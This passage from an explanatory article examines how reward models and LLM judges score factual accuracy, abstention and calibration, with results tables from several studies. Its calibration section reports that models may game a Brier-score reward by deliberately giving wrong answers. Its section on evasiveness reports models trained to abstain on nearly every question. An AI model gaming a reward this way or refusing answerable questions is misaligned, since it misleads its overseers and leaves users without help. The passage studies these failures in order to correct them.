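|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (baseline) | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA-3 | 69.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (baseline) | 61.8% | 42.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 28.2% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 27.2% |

The reward models mostly beat the baselines, which have the names of ordinary language models in the results. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models' activations capture human preferences. But they also describe the baselines as trained on preference data, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from preference training.

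The reward models in the last two rows have identical Easy scores, tie at 90.9% on complexity, and come within 0.1 points of each other on coherence, although they start from different language models. The most likely explanation is that their classifiers gave every response, or nearly every one, the same label. If so, a classifier could score 74.5% on the Easy version by calling every response correct, and none of the reward models in the published results did better than that. The two models' Hard scores are consistent with this explanation, since both are below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels. If the explanation is right, the results are weak evidence that reward models hold much information about correctness, at least in a form that a simple classifier can learn quickly.

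The labels are also annotators' ratings, with the overlap between correctness and general approval described earlier.

Wang and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each to train a policy. Accuracy on the Hard tests correlated above 0.8 with the policies' win rates for every quality. But more training data could have improved both, so the correlation doesn't show that the rewards depended on what the classifiers detected. A more direct test would remove a reward model's truth direction and measure how much less often it scored correct answers above incorrect ones.

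### Scoring a solution without its question

Researchers can also test what a reward depends on by removing or replacing part of the input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with mathematics reward models, which learn from solutions labelled right or wrong and estimate the probability that a new solution is correct. They either removed the problem or replaced it with a different one, then used the resulting rewards for best-of-N selection.

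The table shows the average accuracy of the selected solutions on four mathematics tests, with 16 solutions per problem for the Skywork model and 8 for the other two. The outcome model learned to judge finished solutions, and the process models learned to judge each step.

| Reward model | No selection | Problem included | Problem removed | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
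| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Removing the problem reduced the Skywork model's gain from selection by only 0.4 points, but the full gain was only 2.1 points. Without the problem, the three reward models each kept a similar share of their gains, between 71% and 81%. The rankings of solutions also changed less when the problem was removed than when half of the solution was removed.

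Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent and complete, but don't truly understand how it relates to the problem. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A mathematical solution usually restates the numbers it needs, so a competent person could also find many errors without seeing the problem. The reward models also responded to the problem when they were given one. Changing its numbers altered the rewards considerably, especially on school mathematics. When given the wrong problem, the two Llama models selected solutions no better than chance, which is reasonable because none of the solutions answered that problem.

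A preference for consistency is more worrying for factual explanations than for arithmetic, where an error often contradicts something else in the solution. The ocean answer doesn't contradict itself, and a longer version could describe reflection, water and light and still be consistent. A grader needs knowledge from outside the response to recognize the mistake.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

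Generative reward models write out their reasoning, which gives researchers more to inspect. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared that reasoning with a reference explanation of why the better response was better. They counted a correct verdict as spurious if its reasoning missed the decisive point. A grader that picked the scattering answer over the ocean answer for being "clearly worded" would get the verdict right, but it might choose differently if the ocean answer were clearer.

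The table shows results on RewardBench 2, with two responses per comparison. The last column counts only verdicts in which the choice is right and the reasons match.

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Spurious share of correct verdicts | Correct with matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 92.6% | 3.4% | 89.4% |

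RRM-32B, a specialised reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model, would score equally well on an ordinary benchmark. The researchers used each to train a policy. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. Spurious verdicts may explain the difference, since a policy can learn to produce whatever superficial features the grader cites. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it covers only two graders and they also differ in other respects.

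Training a model only on verdicts can increase the share of its correct verdicts that are spurious, meaning that the reasons behind them are wrong. After such training, Qwen3-14B's accuracy was almost unchanged at 88.1%, but the spurious share rose from 20.1% to 29.0%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the model only if its reasons matched as well as its verdict, accuracy reached 92.0% and the spurious share fell to 14.6%.

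Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also decided which reasons matched them, so the measure partly reflects agreement with Gemini. Gemini's own spurious share was the lowest, at 1.7%. One response can also be better than another for several reasons, so a grader may be marked down unfairly for giving a valid reason that differs from the reference. A grader's written reasons also may not be what determined its verdict, so it could learn to give acceptable explanations for verdicts it reached on other grounds.

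Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, try to prevent this by making the reasons come first. Their reward model lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Factual errors are material, while length and formatting usually aren't. It then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them and chooses. In the final stage of training, the reward is

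```
reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) × match with reference reasons
```

so a correct choice earns nothing if none of its reasons match. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.1% on RM-Bench's chat items, the highest in the paper's comparison. The paper claims to surpass all open reward models, but its main comparison omits the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The best of those models averages 96.0% on RM-Bench as a whole, compared with 76.1% for the new one. Requiring good reasons may still help on unfamiliar comparisons, but a reward model that writes no reasons can score far higher on this benchmark.

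### Shortcuts from the training data

A reward model can also make the right choice by recognising something peculiar to its dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such shortcuts in two collections of human preferences. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each collection, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times. For each pair, they compared the average probability the models gave to the human's choice:

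```
memorisation = probability when trained on the pair - probability when not
```

If a pair gets 95% in the first case and 60% in the second, its memorisation score is 0.35. The researchers then trained another model to predict these scores from features of the responses and of the people who rated them.

The reward models memorised many pairs in which people had strongly preferred one response. One might instead expect them to handle these obvious cases by general rules and memorise the close calls. In PRISM, one of the two collections, the training formula used the strength of the preference, which may have encouraged this memorisation. But the pattern also appeared in the other collection, which gave the reward models no measure of preference strength.

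PRISM contains responses from 21 language models, and which model had written a response was the strongest predictor of the reward models' performance. The reward models had learned to recognise the writing of language models that people generally liked. This worked unless a usually disliked model had written the better response, in which case they often failed on pairs they hadn't seen. They also did worse when the same model had written both responses, because they couldn't use authorship to tell the responses apart.

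As on the original RewardBench, a reward model can appear to know the facts when it is only recognising a better model's writing. A reward model that relied on this would still choose the ocean answer over the scattering explanation if a popular model wrote the first and an unpopular model wrote the second.

In the other collection, the reward models had unusual trouble with new pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and the other participants in command of English or choice of topics. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second recruitment wave, so the reward models may have memorised traces of the dataset's recruitment process.

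None of the groups of response features covered factual accuracy, so the study doesn't show how much weight accuracy had compared with these shortcuts. It also identifies another shortcut, which is relevant to answers like "I don't know". Pairs were much easier for the reward models when the chosen response did what the user asked and the rejected one refused. A reward model that relied on this difference would add to the penalty for refusals already present in the crowdworkers' ratings.

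## When declining to answer should win

The annotators and reward models in earlier sections tended to mark down "I don't know" whatever the alternative. That is reasonable when the model could have answered correctly, but not when the other response is a guess. To teach a grader the difference, a developer needs preference pairs of both kinds. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, created them by controlling which documents a model could use.

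### One question, with and without its source

The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from the state's Criminal Charge Book. Four language models answered every question using only ten passages that the researchers supplied. In the answerable condition, the supporting passage was one of the ten. In the unanswerable condition, the researchers removed it and every other passage on the same topic. They chose the remaining passages in three ways, at random, by shared keywords or by similar meaning. Each question therefore had six sets of passages, and the models gave 2,400 responses in all.

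Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the responses, and a fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. If the passages contain the answer, the rule compares two responses in this order:

1. Answer behaviour: an attempt beats an abstention.
2. Faithfulness: a response that the passages fully support beats one that they don't.
3. Correctness: a response that agrees with the reference answer beats one that doesn't.
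4. Completeness: a response with the conditions and exceptions needed to justify its conclusion beats one without them.

The first difference decides the comparison. If the passages don't contain the answer, only answer behaviour counts, and an abstention beats any attempt.

One question is whether a judge must excuse a juror who knows the accused. According to the supporting passage, the court may excuse a potential juror who cannot consider the case impartially. One response was "No", because the passage permits the court to excuse the juror but doesn't require it. Another was that the context was insufficient. Under the rule, "No" is the better response when the passage is provided. Without the passage, the better response is that the context is insufficient, even though "No" is still the right answer in law. A grader therefore has to check the responses against the passages, because it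 can't get both cases right from the wording of the responses alone.

Four responses allow six comparisons per set of passages, or 3,600 in total. The two responses tied under the rule in 2,380 of them, which left 1,220 preference pairs.

| Passages contain the answer? | Deciding difference | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Attempt beats abstention | 610 |
| No | Abstention beats attempt | 347 |
| Yes | Faithfulness | 169 |
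| Yes | Correctness | 56 |
| Yes | Completeness | 38 |

The rule's weakness as a standard of factual accuracy is that answer behaviour comes first, so when the answer is in the passages, even a false attempt beats an abstention. OpenAI's ranking puts abstentions above false attempts. About a fifth of the attempts in the answerable condition were unfaithful, incorrect or incomplete, so some of the 610 pairs probably train a grader to prefer a bad answer to none. Ranking abstentions between correct and incorrect attempts would avoid this.

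The labels seem consistent. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs using other language models' labels, only 1.2% reversed direction, partly because 957 of the pairs depend only on whether a response attempts an answer, which is easy to see. The models agreed much less about faithfulness, and no legal experts checked the labels.

### Graders before and after training

Franzone and colleagues tested existing graders on ContextualJudgeBench, an earlier benchmark with similar pairs on general subjects. The table shows how often each grader chose correctly between an attempt and an abstention.

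| Grader | Answer present: prefers the attempt | Answer absent: prefers the abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 70.0% | 2.0% |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | 88.6% | 32.0% |
| SFR-Judge-8B | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-8B before training | 74.4% | 30.0% |
| Ministral-8B after training | 93.0% | 78.0% |

The percentages are consistent with about 50 pairs per column, so the Skywork reward model seems to have scored a justified abstention higher than a substantive reply only once. We can't tell from this whether it failed to detect that the answer was missing or detected it and still scored the substantive reply higher.

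The researchers used Ministral-8B, an ordinary language model, as a grader by taking the probability it assigned to a response's words as the score. They then trained it with direct preference optimization on 1,600 general pairs and 940 legal ones. Both of its figures rose, so it learned more than to score abstentions higher in general.

On the legal pairs, the results depended heavily on length. Abstentions averaged 11 or 12 tokens, while the paired attempts averaged about 100, and a score based on word probabilities is sensitive to length differences. Training on the original legal pairs raised Ministral's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Training on the general pairs alone raised it to 67.6%, although they contain no law. The researchers then rewrote abstentions and rejected responses to make their lengths more similar. With the rewritten pairs, accuracy reached 81.8%, and adding the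 general pairs raised it to 84.9%.

The test pairs seem to have been rewritten in the same way, so part of this gain may come from familiarity with that style. Some of what the grader learned carried over to American housing law, where its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Two other models improved by less than 3 points there. The researchers didn't use any of these graders to train a policy, so it's unknown whether a policy trained with one would learn to abstain at the right times.

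### When a guess pays

In the legal test, the researchers decided whether an answer was available. A policy that answers from memory has only some chance q of being right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Then

```
expected reward for answering = q - L(1 - q)
```

This is greater than the 0 points for abstaining when

```
q > L / (1 + L)
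```

With L = 1, the policy should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%.

When wrong answers carry no penalty, L is 0 and so is the threshold. If a policy has a 20% chance of correctly explaining why the sky is blue, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with no chance of being right also earns 0, so abstaining never scores higher than guessing. With L = 1, the same 20% guess would lose 0.6 points on average.

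The calculation also works for reward models with other scales. If a correct answer scores c, an abstention a and a wrong answer w, answering pays when

```
q > (a - w) / (c - w)
```

The invented reward model in the first section gave the correct answer 2.20, the plain ocean answer 0.90 and "I don't know" 0, so its threshold is -0.69. Since a probability can't be negative, a policy trained on those rewards should answer even when it is certain to be wrong. A reward model that scores falsehoods above abstentions is therefore worse in this respect than a checking program that gives both 0.

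### Exams without a penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that language models keep stating falsehoods partly because graders don't penalize wrong answers. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

The argument has two parts, and the first concerns the initial training on text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the analysis predicts that the resulting model will state false birthdays at least 20% of the time.

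Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in such cases, and the second part explains why it often doesn't. When a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about its chances. If two models know the same things, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser gets the higher score. If it guesses on 100 questions with a 10% chance of being right on each, it gains about 10 points and loses no points for the roughly 90 false answers.

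Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention may score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

They propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 - t) points for errors, which is the formula above solved for L. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold matters because the best policy depends on it. If test-takers don't know the penalty, a model that often declines to answer will score higher under some penalties and one that usually guesses will score higher under others. They also want these penalties in established benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests would have little influence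 while the main leaderboards still rewarded guessing.

The argument shows that guessing raises benchmark scores, but not how much of the guessing in finished models comes from the benchmarks, since developers don't have to train for a leaderboard. Scoring affects models more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the same 1-or-0 rule is the training signal.

### Telling models about the penalty

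If models guess because they treat errors as unpenalized, telling them about a penalty should make them guess less. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this in *Honesty over Accuracy* with 11 frontier models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They let the models abstain, told them that each error would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and asked them to maximize their expected score.

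The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of their answers wrong. Their error rates barely changed as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 point to 100. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages -9.1 points per question, while one that never answers gets 0.

The researchers conclude that models lack a learned policy for deciding when to abstain. Overconfidence could produce much the same result, since a model that assigns full confidence to every answer has no reason to abstain, whatever the penalty for a wrong one. But some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and answered anyway. The models tested include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, and newer ones may behave differently.

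### Training with three rewards

Training has had much more effect than instructions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for an error. The method samples several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group with only errors and abstentions, the abstentions score above average, so the model learns to abstain on such questions. If a group contains two correct answers, one abstention and one error, the abstention scores below the average of 0.25, so the model learns to attempt an answer.

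If abstentions also earn -1, the model learns nothing from a group without a correct answer, because every response has the same reward. The researchers also tested this two-valued reward, and values of -0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a test of factual questions, when the model was given retrieved documents. The threshold comes from the general formula above.

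| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| -1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| -0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstentions rise with the threshold, as the formula predicts. The second row also supports Kalai and colleagues, since training that gave no advantage to abstaining almost eliminated it.

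Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward, which gives 0 for abstaining, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and errors by 20.1 points. That trade is worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than 3.7/20.1, or about 0.18, of the benefit from a correct answer. Averaged across four tests, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and errors by 28.9 points, which raises the threshold to only 0.27. On a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-valued reward gave wrong answers nearly every time.

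Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. This is partly because their main measure, accuracy minus error rate, also values abstentions at 0. If an abstention is worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, at about 52 points against 49 for the model trained with 0. The right reward depends on how bad errors and abstentions are for the user.

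### Rewarding calibration

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. An obvious reward is the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence s and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability q of being right, stating s = q minimises the average penalty, which is then q(1 - q).

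Used alone, this reward can favor deliberately wrong answers over honest ones. An honest answer that is 80% likely to be right loses 0.16 on average. A deliberately wrong or empty answer with zero confidence loses nothing, because the model can be certain that it won't count as correct. A model that gave only such answers would be perfectly calibrated but useless. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that larger models in particular may exploit the reward by giving wrong answers on purpose.

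Their remedy is to add a point for being correct:

```
reward = correct - (s - correct)²
```

If the model states its true confidence q, its expected reward is q - q(1 - q), or q². The answer with an 80% chance of being correct now gets 0.64 and the deliberately wrong one still gets 0, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its true confidence.

This fix doesn't work for every calibration penalty. A logarithmic penalty also encourages honest confidence, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty. With the same extra point, any answer less than about 65% likely to be right would have a negative expected reward, so a deliberately wrong answer would again be better.

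Damani and colleagues removed some of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the result. Rewarding correctness alone produced 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward produced 62.1% and 0.03. On six other tests, the calibration error was 0.21 with the combined reward and 0.46 with the correctness reward, so the combined reward still helped, but much of the error remained. Unlike the adjusted rewards for stated confidence in the section on hedging, the combined reward also made the model better at separating right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.69.

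### One model for every threshold

A medical service and a quiz app need different thresholds, and training a separate model for each is expensive. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training a single model on mathematics problems with the penalty stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points between penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points for models trained separately on each penalty. An earlier attempt by other researchers had hardly any effect.

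He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace that earlier failure largely to a detail of the training method. The standard method subtracts a group's average reward from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are correct and half are wrong:

```
L = 1:  rewards 1 and -1,  mean  0,  deviation 1  →  +1 and -1
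L = 9:  rewards 1 and -9,  mean -4,  deviation 5  →  +1 and -1
```

The division removes the effect of the penalty except in the rare groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, where some of it remains.

The researchers dropped the division and, as training went on, scaled down the rewards for high thresholds so that large penalties wouldn't dominate training. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

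That is the first clear success with a single model, but 81% is still below the requested 90%. The shortfall was much larger on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, where the 30-billion-parameter version missed its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. The researchers also scored each model by its rewards across all thresholds. On this test their model scored -0.132, better than the -0.309 of a model trained only for correctness but worse than the 0 it would have got by never answering. Abstaining matters most on facts a model has never learned, but this model apparently learned to estimate its chances of being right much better on mathematics problems than on those facts.

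### Evasiveness and exploration

Rewarding abstention can produce models that decline too often. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to write "I don't know" for questions it has repeatedly failed. On school mathematics, which wasn't part of its training, the R-Tuning model abstained 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% of the problems right, down from 83.0% before training. Their own model, trained with reinforcement learning, abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. A plausible explanation is that R-Tuning taught a habit of abstaining, while reinforcement learning compared each abstention with the model's own attempts.

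Large penalties can cause the same problem in reinforcement learning. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate models on logic puzzles with penalties from 0 to 20. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell from around 15% to below 2%, and the models abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

Such a collapse is hard to reverse because it also stops exploration. A policy improves on hard problems when its occasional successes are reinforced. If it succeeds 10% of the time and the penalty is 9, each attempt loses 8 points on average, so training discourages attempts before the policy can improve. Once every sampled response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and provide no learning signal.

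A high penalty doesn't always lead to this. With a penalty of 10, the abstention rate on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell to 10%, while the rate on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. The model evidently made enough attempts to discover which puzzles it could solve. Lower penalties reduce the risk, and mixing penalties might too. He and colleagues set the threshold to 0 in about 10% of their training examples, which encourages the model to attempt an answer no matter how unsure it is.

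They also checked whether learning to abstain had reduced the model's ability, since a lower share of correct answers can mean that a model knows less or that it withholds correct answers. With the threshold set to 0 at test time, their 30-billion-parameter model got 64.1% right, compared with 64.0% for one trained only for correctness. The 4-billion-parameter versions scored 57.4% and 58.2%, respectively. On competition mathematics, the first increases in the threshold removed many wrong answers and almost no correct ones. These results make it unlikely that reduced exploration caused a large loss of ability, at least with this mixture of thresholds.

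Withholding answers can still have a downside. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on harder mathematics problems, a penalty of 1 reduced errors from 11.4% to 6.25% and correct answers by only about 1 percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced errors to 2.75%, but correct answers fell from about 89% to 63%. The second model would often frustrate a user who has no other source.

Declining does less harm if someone else can take over the question. The researchers gave each problem to the most cautious model first, and passed it to a less cautious one whenever that model abstained. The sequence left out the model trained without a penalty, and it got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong with an average of 1.53 queries per problem. The model it left out got about as many right on its own, but 11.4% wrong. The legal pairs offer another safeguard, because in half of them an attempt is ranked above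 an abstention. A grader trained on such pairs can penalise a model for declining when the answer is in the documents, provided that the attempts it learns to prefer are correct.

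## Giving the grader an answer key or sources

A developer can give an LLM judge a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare each response with. The judge then needs very little physics to grade the sky question, because it only has to check whether each explanation agrees with the reference. The scattering explanation does, and the ocean explanation doesn't. Where many different answers are acceptable, the developer can instead supply source documents and have the grader check individual claims against them.

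### Judges that can't answer the question

The judges in JudgeBench had no answer key, and they did little better than guessing on questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer consistently. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a key helps. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench.

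Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each response and counted it as wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges and had to pick the correct response from pairs in which one was correct and the other incorrect. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie.

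The table separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. It gives the judge's agreement with the annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
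| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | -0.08 | -0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's agreement dropped from 0.78 on questions it could answer to 0.30 on questions it couldn't, and Phi-4's dropped to chance. This is likely because a judge works out its own answer and favours the response that resembles it. A judge whose own answer is the ocean story would then mark the scattering explanation as wrong. The fourth column fits this account, since a judge's own answer helped only when it was right.

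Giving the judge a human-written reference restored most of the lost agreement. Even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, reached 0.63 on questions it had answered incorrectly. Part of the gain may come from the annotators having used the same references. If a reference contained an error, the judge and the annotators could agree on a wrong verdict.

Stronger judges still need an answer key for hard calculations. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with computed answers to questions about perovskites, a class of materials used in solar cells.

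| Judge | Answer key | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

These figures imply that about 20% of the answers were right, so Qwen3-8B without a key overstated accuracy threefold. Claude's estimate without a key, 23.0%, was close only because the wrong answers it accepted nearly offset the right answers it rejected. It rejected almost a third of the right answers, and a policy trained on its verdicts would lose reward for each of those.

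Other studies also report overstated scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges rated single responses without a reference, and their ratings clustered near the top of the scale. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) examined this tendency to overrate in experiments covering three languages.

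### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

The benefit depends on the key being right. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. The researchers also gave judges several kinds of reference for questions that GPT-4o could answer. Average agreement was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. A developer can therefore have a model write the key, as long as someone checks it.

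Judge models sometimes overrule the answer key. Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases in which a judge identified the reference as wrong and graded the response correctly. But overruling the key produces wrong grades when the key is right. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges become unreliable when the reference conflicts with the answer the judge model would have given.

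A key can also be correct but incomplete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied short factual questions with lists of accepted answers. A program that required an exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. LLM judges tolerate different wording, but they can underrate correct answers that are missing from the list. On 26 such answers, judges that saw only the list gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

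Because these errors nearly all go in one direction, they can distort other measurements. Suppose an answer is correct, and one method of estimating confidence gives it 100% while another gives it 72%. Under the Brier score from the previous section, the methods lose

```
graded as correct:  (1 - 1.00)² = 0.00    (1 - 0.72)² = 0.08
graded as wrong:    (0 - 1.00)² = 1.00    (0 - 0.72)² = 0.52
```

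If the answer key omits a correct answer, a method that correctly gave that answer high confidence scores worse. In Feng and colleagues' pilot study, the confidence methods that scored best under exact matching did worse than the model's own stated confidence under human grading. With a rule of accepting only answers above 80% confidence, these methods accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 than stated confidence did and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. A follow-up with new questions found a much smaller difference in the Brier score, and that difference could be due to chance.

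A reference answer can even make a judge worse when a task has many good answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Judges made more precise complaints when they saw the original article, but adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. One plausible reason is that judges treat any difference from the reference as an error, although two accurate summaries can include different facts. Good explanations can also include different facts. For example, an explanation of why the sky is blue might mention the eye's sensitivity to blue, which a short reference about scattering would leave out.

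### Showing the judge the source

Judges were much more accurate when they were given the source text. Kumar and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors a judge catches and the share of error-free text it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. On a collection of claims with source texts, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Every judge with the source beat all three without it, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

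In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant with three retrieved passages replied that it couldn't answer from them. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot. As with the legal questions in the previous section, the wording alone didn't show whether declining was justified.

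The judge needs only the relevant part of a source. In one test, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors. Irrelevant text is riskier, since a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

Bad verdicts can also make a model's responses worse if the model acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its responses to instructions that a program could check. The original responses met 84% of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions, the revised responses met only 70%. They met 87% when the model was just told to revise, and 90% when it was given an exact list of its failures. The judge's false complaints evidently led the model to change things that were right.

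### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A long answer can be partly true, which a single verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't capture. A claim-level reward breaks the answer up in four steps:

1. A language model splits the response into separate claims that someone could verify.
2. A search program retrieves evidence for each claim, for instance ten web results.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
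4. A formula combines the verdicts into one number.

The simplest formula is precision, the number of supported claims S divided by the total number of claims T. Suppose a response to the sky question makes four claims: sunlight contains many colours, air molecules scatter it, they scatter blue light more than red, and the sky also picks up blue from the ocean. Evidence supports the first three, so the response scores 3/4.

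If the answer also included six true statements that don't address the question, such as "The Pacific is the largest ocean" and "The Sun is a star," nine of its ten claims would be supported and its score would rise to 0.90. The false claim about the ocean would remain, and the reader would be no better informed about the sky.

A relevance filter uses a language model to remove claims that don't address the question. Leaving the six extra claims out of the calculation returns the score to 0.75. A stricter version keeps them in the total but gives no credit for them, which lowers the score to 0.30. This stricter version discourages padding but also penalises background that a reader might want.

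Precision also has the opposite weakness, because a response that makes only one safe claim scores 1.00. A coverage term corrects this by setting a target of K supported claims. Coverage is S/K, capped at 1, and developers often combine it with precision in the F1 score, which is low if either is low. With K = 6, the invented responses score as follows.

| Response | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
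| Three of four claims supported | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Same, with six irrelevant true claims | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| One true claim only | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
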